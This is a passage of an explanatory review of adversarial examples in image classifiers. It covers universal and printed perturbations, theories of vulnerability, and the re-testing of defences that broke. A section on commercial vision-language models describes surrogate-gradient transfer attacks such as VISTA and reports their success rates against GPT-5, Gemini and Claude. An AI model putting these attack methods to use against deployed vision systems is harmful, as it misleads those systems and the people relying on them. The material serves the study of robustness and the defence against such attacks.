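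| CaffeNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% |

The fooling rates were almost the same on new images as on the images used to compute the pattern, so the pattern had not merely adapted to those images. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Most perturbed images ended up in one of a few dominant classes, although the method does not aim at any particular class.

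These patterns also transfer between networks. The one computed on VGG-19 had a fooling rate of at least 53.6% on each of the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39.2%. An attacker could therefore add a stored pattern to any photograph without computing a gradient, querying the target network or knowing anything about it.

A network has many such patterns, so learning to ignore one is not enough. Processing the training images in a different order gave a clearly different pattern for the same network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images altered with ten universal patterns, then computed a new pattern for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%.

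### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether a perturbation still works after the picture is printed and photographed. They computed perturbations for the ImageNet network Inception v3, printed the altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone, and cropped the pictures out automatically. They did not adapt the perturbations to printing. Each setting used 102 randomly chosen images. The last column of the table shows what they call the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stopped working after printing and photographing.

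| Attack, L∞ 16/255 | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photos | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photos of the unaltered pictures was between 71% and 80%. The attacks ranked in the reverse of their order on the image files. The one-step attack was the weakest on the files but most often still worked in the photos, just as it transferred better than the basic iterative method from ResNet-50 to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on finer adjustments, which printing and photography destroy. Smaller perturbations were also more fragile, and at 2/255, photographing the prints undid 61.1% of the one-step attacks.

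Choosing the pictures in advance helped only some attacks. In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after it. Accuracy on photos of the one-step examples fell to 5.1%, but accuracy on photos from the iterative attack aimed at the least likely class was 87.5%, higher than with randomly chosen pictures. High confidence on the image file therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an iterative attack will still work in a photo.

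The researchers also simulated parts of the process separately. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks, but blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of iterative ones. The attacker had full access to the network in these experiments. In a separate demonstration, some of the printed pictures fooled a phone app that ran a different network.

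Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion for handwritten digits, such as those on a scanned cheque. They took 10,000 FGSM examples, all misclassified by an MNIST network, and imitated a scanner by shifting each image by a pixel, adding noise, blurring, cropping and resizing. The network then classified 79.7% of them correctly. They also tested two common processing steps on the same examples without the imitated scan: averaging the network's predictions over five slightly different crops gave 90.9% accuracy, and turning every pixel fully black or white, as text-recognition software often does, gave 99.2%. They concluded that, for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

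That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Graese and colleagues used examples in which ε was only just large enough to cause an error, which are the easiest to undo, and nobody had computed the perturbations to survive a scanner. Turning pixels black or white works well on digits because they are already nearly black and white, but it would ruin a colour photograph. It also can't remove a change that turns a black pixel fully white, which an L0 attack can make.

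Attacks work much better on photographed prints when they account for the effects of printing and photography. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), the network correctly classified photographed prints with ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of 2/255 to 16/255. The researchers then changed how the attack computes its gradient. At each step, it calculates the loss from the picture as it looks after printing and photography, but ignores those distortions when passing the gradient back to the pixels. In many cases, accuracy on the photos fell to zero, although the same perturbations worked poorly on the original files. The test used only six pictures, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

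Changes in distance and angle are a further obstacle. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, the printed examples of Kurakin's group seem to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. Most physical attacks therefore use conspicuous changes instead of faint ones. They confine the perturbation to a sticker, a patch or glasses frames, but don't limit how much the pixels there can change. The result is easy to see, though a passer-by may take it for decoration or graffiti.

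*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes altered road signs that fooled sign classifiers at high rates in drive-by tests. The survey also reports an earlier claim that adversarial examples are no concern for object detection in self-driving cars, because the view from a moving car keeps changing. The sign tests are evidence against a general claim of that kind, but they used perturbations designed to withstand changes of view.

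### Commercial vision-language models

CLIP chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a general vision-language model such as GPT-5 describes a picture in free text, so testers usually pick a second picture as the target and count the attack as successful if the model's description of the altered picture fits the target. The attacker can't compute gradients through a commercial model, but can compute them through the image-processing parts of public models, which serve as surrogates. The usual loss, 1 − cos(h(x + δ), h(x_t)), compares the surrogate's internal features h for the altered picture x + δ with those for the target picture x_t.

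In October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* tested several such attacks on 100 pairs of pictures, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Their own method, VISTA, covers parts of the picture one at a time and has a model describe what is left. It then uses eight surrogate models to compute a perturbation concentrated on the parts that most affect the description. One version queries only a public model, Qwen3-VL, and sends the target nothing before the final picture. The other queries the target itself 121 times per picture.

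| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, one surrogate | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, no queries to the target | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, 121 queries to the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The earlier M-Attack and FOA-Attack already worked on GPT-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, and VISTA's results on those models differ from theirs by only a few points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. VISTA clearly did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the best earlier attack reached 20% success. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy left out the step that finds the important parts of the picture, success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%. Extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before answering, gave Claude little protection, since the version of the attack without queries still succeeded on 60%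 of pictures.

However, an attack counted as successful if an automatic score of similarity between the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture reached only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. People agreed with the automatic verdict on 93.7% of the 300 samples checked. Under a stricter measure, which requires the description to mention or imply all three keywords chosen for the target picture, VISTA with queries succeeded on 22% of pictures for GPT-5, 17% for Gemini and 13% for Claude. The attack thus often makes a model describe something related to the target, but rarely the whole scene. The perturbation is also fairly large, with a root-mean-square change of about 8 grey levels, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report weaker results with smaller perturbations.

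Results also differed widely between models in other tests from 2026. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective against commercial models, so it combines several surrogates with input variation for its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested a targeted attack on small public models. The attack succeeded on more than 45% of pictures for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but on only about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Phi's resistance to that attack may not extend to others. For example, M-Attack reached only 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but VISTA reached 64% without querying it.

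## Why are networks open to such small changes?

Researchers do not agree on what causes adversarial examples. A good explanation has to account for why a small computed perturbation changes a network's prediction when much larger random noise does not, why nearly every kind of network is affected, and why a perturbation made for one network often works on another. The main proposals concern the way many small changes add up, the patterns networks learn from their training images, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and the way networks store what they have learned.

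### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who pointed out that a linear score can change a lot even if no single pixel does. Suppose an image's score is w · x, with n weights of average absolute size m. As in the worked example of a linear score, the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, for a total shift of

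w · δ = ε|w₁| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn.

The L∞ size of the change stays at ε regardless of the number of values n in the image, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

Random noise of the same L∞ size moves the score much less. If each value moves up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the terms cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²), or εm√n when all the weights have the same magnitude m. In that case, the computed change moves the score √n times as far, which is about 388 times for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. Real weights differ in magnitude, which lowers the ratio, to about 310 for weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

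Goodfellow's group argued that deep networks share this weakness because their designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces. The group also tested a network of RBF units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in its errors was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

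If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, not the tiny pockets Szegedy's group had proposed. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and found that the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of ε. The importance of direction also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained for the same task may learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an example computed on the maxout network, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks hardly helped. The group still misclassified 91.1% of the examples computed against it, so the quirks of individual networks were not the main cause.

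A large n is not enough by itself. Suppose someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four and gives every copy the original weight. The shift εmn quadruples, but so does the picture's own score, so the ε needed to cancel that score stays the same. The argument works only if the weights respond much more strongly to the computed pattern than to the picture, and it doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

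A direct test also gave evidence against the assumption of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an algorithm called ExactLine that finds every point where a straight line through the input space passes from one linear piece of a network to another. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of these boundaries, though it would have crossed none if both images lay on the same piece. It also usually crossed more boundaries per unit of distance than a line in a random direction did. In one comparison of ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio between these two rates was 1.36, with the middle half of the cases between 0.99 and 1.76.

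Crossing many pieces matters much only if their slopes differ noticeably, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line. They found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so more linear behaviour was associated with more robustness. This is evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Small changes can still add up, as the sum εmn shows, but they can change a linear score substantially only if its slope is steep.

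### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the steep slopes come from the data. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

- useful if the average of y · g(x) is above zero
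- robustly useful if the average of y · g(x + δ) stays above zero even when the attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each image.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature "non-robust" if it helps predict the correct label but small changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use non-robust features along with robust ones.

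An example with two measurements shows how the most accurate linear classifier can be open to small changes. Suppose class A averages (1, 0.1) and class B averages (−1, −0.1), and the measurements vary independently with Gaussian standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The second measurement has smaller values but separates the classes better, because each class average lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with one for the first measurement. The most accurate linear classifier therefore gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first, and it is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker can flip its answer for an average member of class A with a change of length 0.125, almost all of it in the second measurement. A classifier that used only the first measurement would withstand changes of up to 1 for that member, but would be right only 84% of the time.

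To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD toward the target, within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 or 3 for a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes.
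4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

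Guessing would give 10% and 11%. The result with fixed targets is the most striking because every training picture labelled "deer" shows a cat. A network that had learned only what people see in those pictures would call the cats in the test set deer and score below chance. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of the target classes.

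In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features. For each image x, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. They gave the adjusted image x's label. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
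|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The first three networks received the same kind of training on different images, so the gain in the third row comes from the data. That gain is still much smaller than the gain from adversarial training.

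This account would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. If fragile features belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the images with fixed targets, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. Ordinarily trained networks of the kinds that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the explanation, although the comparison covers only five kinds of network.

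In 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies to the work of Ilyas's group. Gabriel Goh measured how much robust, visible information leaks into the set with random targets, and found that it allows a little test accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible information points to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify well. Ilyas's group accept that fragile features need not be the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms the relabelling result and calls examples that do not directly use fragile features "adversarial bugs".

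It remains unclear how many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs in this sense. The theory also defines a feature very broadly, as any predictive function of the pixels, so it doesn't identify the patterns that a network has learned or explain how the network represents them.

### Images in a space with thousands of dimensions

Training images constrain a classifier only in directions in which they vary. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (Tanay, Andrews and Griffin, 2018) illustrates this with a linear classifier with weights w and a direction u for which u · x = 0 for every natural image x. Replacing w with w + k·u does not change the score of any natural image, but the distance from an image to the decision boundary becomes |w · x| / ‖w + k·u‖₂, which shrinks toward zero as k grows.

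When Tanay and colleagues raised k from 0 to 100 on handwritten 3s and 7s, the error rate stayed at 2.0%, but the perturbation needed to turn a 3 into a 7 kept shrinking. They then changed the first layer of a network that reads house numbers in photographs, using 32 directions in which the photographs barely vary. Its test accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 size of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067. High test accuracy therefore places no useful limit on how fragile a classifier can be.

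These researchers introduced the weakness on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it ordinary training produces. Directions in which natural images never vary can't explain the relabelling experiment either, because they carry no information about an ordinary image's class.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of pixel space a network assigns to a class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9, then repeated this from many other starting points. To estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images, they used the participation ratio,

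(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λ's are the variances along the set's main directions. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. CLIP's regions, in a space of 150,528 values, had ratios above 135,000, while natural images had a ratio of about 20. The ratio was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of meaningless letters, and the samples looked like noise in both cases.

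The proposed explanation is that a region with nearly full dimension passes close to every image. To illustrate this, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance from a random point in a 3,072-dimensional cube to a randomly placed ellipsoid. The squared distance was about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, so the model reproduces the trend but not how close real adversarial examples are.

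In a comparison of 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, and those regions lay farther from random noise. The most robust networks still had ratios of about 250. In the network with a robust accuracy of 71%, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer.

The correlation doesn't show which factor causes the other. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify random noise as a cat, the sampled images will be almost the same as the noise they started from, and random noise has nearly full dimension. So a high ratio may be another symptom of vulnerability.

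### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some theorems say that every classifier must have adversarial examples in high dimensions. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that takes up half the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. It assumes that the images of a class lie in the unit cube with a density of at most U, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. With probability at least

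1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

an image of the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε.

If images covered the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a distance of 1 would be enough for at least 99.3% of them. Real images are spread very unevenly. If the CIFAR-10 images of a class covered only half of the range of each value, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, or 52 times the usual budget.

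Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by reducing high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixel values but not what the pictures show. As the resolution rose, the volume that each class occupied shrank exponentially, contrary to what most such theorems assume. Attacks still became easier, needing less distortion for a given success rate. Targeted attacks needed only a little more distortion than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as the resolution increased. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the architecture of the networks.

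Ilyas and colleagues object to explanations based on concentration of measure because people have already trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets. Concentration of measure may set some limit on robustness, but it can't explain why an ordinary network is so much less robust than an adversarially trained one on the same images.

### Too little data or too small a network

A robust classifier may need more training data than an accurate one. In a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows as √n, where n is the number of values in each example. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a lack of information alone would not explain how a network can learn from relabelled adversarial images. They still consider the model compatible with their own account, because a network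 that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each image and so needs more images.

Fitting N training examples with partly random labels takes roughly N adjustable weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, if the data are sufficiently spread out, fitting them with a function that changes slowly everywhere takes roughly N × n weights, where n is the number of input values per example. This is because a network with p weights that fits the data must have a slope of at least the order of √(Nn/p) somewhere. For the 60,000 MNIST training images of 784 values each, N × n is about 47 million.

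The number for real digits may be much lower, since they vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. The theorem also gives only a minimum network size. A network can have enough weights for a smooth fit and still learn a steep one, because ordinary training does not require smoothness.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing from data, so any vulnerability it has must come from its structure. Proofs published since 2020 have shown that, for an input x with n dimensions, random fully connected networks have adversarial examples at an L2 distance of about ‖x‖₂/√n. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) extended this result to random convolutional networks, for which an earlier proof had needed larger perturbations.

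Their theorem covers networks that choose between two classes by the sign of a single output H(x). It assumes a fixed image with all its values between −1 and 1, and weights drawn from Gaussian distributions of the size commonly used at the start of training. With a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step changes the sign of H, and the length of that step does not grow with the size of the image. If most of the image's values are well away from zero, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖₂/√n, where n is the number of values in the image. At n = 150,528, that is about 1/388 of the image's length ‖x‖₂, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture.

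A simplified version of the proof, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

- The output |H(x)| is at most some constant a.
- The gradient of H at x has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 along the whole path. The output moves by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3 over a distance of 2a/C. This is more than the output's original size, so the output crosses zero.

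The theorem requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much from one to the next, a large enough image, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU but not its smooth variants. Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for ReLU but have not proved it.

The proof does not apply to trained networks. Training pushes the outputs for real images away from zero and changes the gradients, and the ExactLine measurements suggest that a trained network's gradient can change greatly over a short distance. Still, the theorem shows that a network can be vulnerable before it has seen any data, so vulnerability does not require fragile features. But a random network's answers are meaningless, so "adversarial" here means only that a small change alters the answer.

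### Features that share directions inside the network

A network may have to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. Interpretability researchers hypothesize that it does so by superposition, in which the network represents each feature as a direction in the layer's activation space and the directions overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations, so the 1,000 class directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

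The overlap causes interference. If feature i has direction vᵢ of length 1 and strength aᵢ, the network reads the strength of feature j as

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

On ordinary images most features are inactive, which keeps the extra terms small. An attacker can activate many features together, so that many small changes again add up, this time inside the network. For example, if 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 0.5.

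*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the vulnerability of small artificial networks to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. It leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) followed up with networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. Making features active less often increased both superposition and vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average overlap between features in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

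Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness in ResNet-18 but not superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders did this more accurately for robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. The drop in superposition suggested by the autoencoders could be a by-product of robustness, because a network that has stopped using fragile features has fewer features to store.

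In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested a small linear network on a task with exact answers. The network had to identify which of k groups of numbers had the largest total, using m hidden units. When m = k, the network could represent the groups without overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When m was smaller than k, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations found by PGD closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between the groups' representations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is expected in a linear network, because the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. The absence of adversarial examples at m = k is better evidence that superposition is the cause.

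Results from the same networks suggest why attacks transfer from one network to another. A network has fewer ways to arrange its feature directions when some inputs often occur together. With independent inputs, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The figure rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs and to 98% when the correlations linked all the classes.

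Evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in that layer but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has room for ten separate class directions but is still vulnerable, so overlap in the last layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Features in earlier layers may also overlap.

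In a transformer without the narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights had a similar effect. It reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson's group conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

### Compatible explanations and the tests that separate them

Several of these explanations can be true of the same network. Fragile features in the data lead training to produce large weights for small signals, and the linear sum explains how an attacker can use those weights. Superposition also lets the features affect one another. Similar weights, similar features and similar overlaps would all produce transfer, so transfer doesn't help to choose between these explanations, and other tests are more informative.

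| Test | What the explanations predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on relabelled adversarial images | Accuracy above chance if the perturbations contain useful features, but not if they are only bugs | 43.7% on CIFAR-10 with fixed targets, but Nakkiran's examples taught no good classifier |
| Attack a network with random weights | Failure if vulnerability requires features learned from data | The attack succeeds, under the theorem's assumptions |
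| Raise the resolution of the same pictures | Easier attacks if the number of dimensions matters | Attacks become easier |
| Reduce superposition in a full-size network while keeping its useful features | A large gain in robustness if superposition is the main cause | Nobody has yet isolated this effect |

The relabelling experiment can't distinguish the fragile-feature explanation from the superposition explanation. Gorton and Lewis argue that adversarial perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, so a network could learn from the perturbations under either explanation. The last test in the table could distinguish the two. If fragility belongs to the feature itself, any network that uses the feature will be vulnerable, regardless of how the network stores it. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another,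 depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. Gorton and Lewis could not run this test because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

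## Why did so many defences fail when they were tested again?

A defence against adversarial examples changes a classifier, or the pictures it receives, to keep its predictions correct under attack. Researchers have published hundreds of defences, and many with high reported robust accuracy lost most of it when someone else attacked them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

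Many defences failed when they were tested again because researchers measure robust accuracy with particular attacks, and the result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Many images stay correctly classified when the attack is weak or the defence is strong, so a high measured accuracy can result from either. A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, because the claim is that no attack within the perturbation budget works.

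### How a defence can hide its gradient

In a simple example, an image has one pixel with value x = 0.62, and a classifier first rounds this value to the nearest tenth. It then subtracts 0.55 to get a score, and predicts class A if the score is positive. Since 0.62 rounds to 0.6, the score is 0.05 and the prediction is A. The attacker may change x by up to 0.1.

PGD, the standard multi-step attack, follows the gradient at x. Here the gradient is zero because 0.619 and 0.621 also round to 0.6, so PGD never changes x. But x = 0.54 is within the budget, rounds to 0.5 and gives a score of −0.05, which means class B. A tester who relied on PGD would count the picture as robust, although a misclassified version is only 0.08 away. Starting PGD from a random point might produce a misclassified version when the picture has one pixel value, but hardly ever when it has thousands.

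The attacker can get past the rounding by treating its slope as 1 when computing the gradient, because the rounded value is always close to x. Three steps of 0.025 then move x from 0.62 to 0.545, which rounds to 0.5.

Many defences failed because they relied on gradient masking, which removes or distorts the gradients that attacks use but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three sources of gradient masking. Rounding and similar operations leave no usable gradient. Randomness inside the defence makes each gradient reflect a single random draw, but an attacker can correct for this by averaging over many draws. Long chains of computation can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

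Masking can also arise by accident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and an attack using cross-entropy lowered that only to 79.67%. The same attack with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%.

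### The two large re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine came with a proof of its claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. The table shows some of the results at an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

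| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding rounds each pixel value and writes it as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 at ten levels. Combined with adversarial training, it was less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone, which kept about 47% accuracy. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as computationally impossible, but that kind of attack reduced their defence's accuracy to 0%.

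The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the reported figures. One of the seven that masked gradients was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers had not intended as a defence.

*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends that designers test their defences against adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack is built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and stays within the threat model. Researchers followed the advice, and the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020.

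Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. The new attacks were simpler than the designers' and used only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so they could have missed an adversarial example even if they had found the highest possible loss.

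Neither group of defences is a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, though they did so before they knew the results. They count a defence as broken when its accuracy falls well below the reported figure, even if it stays above 0%, and they accept that some of the underlying ideas may still help.

### AutoAttack

A poor choice of step size or loss in an attack such as PGD can make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. A defence counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

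| Attack | How it searches | Largest shortfall against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps within the budget | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with a score-ratio loss | Gradient steps toward each of nine wrong classes | under 12 points |
| FAB | Gradient steps toward the smallest perturbation that changes the class | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random changes, using only the class scores | 70 points |

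The last column gives each attack's worst case across 49 defended networks. Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network where another attack did much better. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss but reduced it to 0.00% with the score-ratio loss.

Auto-PGD needs no tuning because it sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, twice the budget, and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. The score-ratio loss, in its basic form, is

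−(s_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ sᵢ) / (s₍₁₎ − s₍₃₎),

where s_y is the score of the correct class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't hide its gradient by scaling up its scores.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. For the remaining network, it was within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test for new defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

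### RobustBench's entry rules

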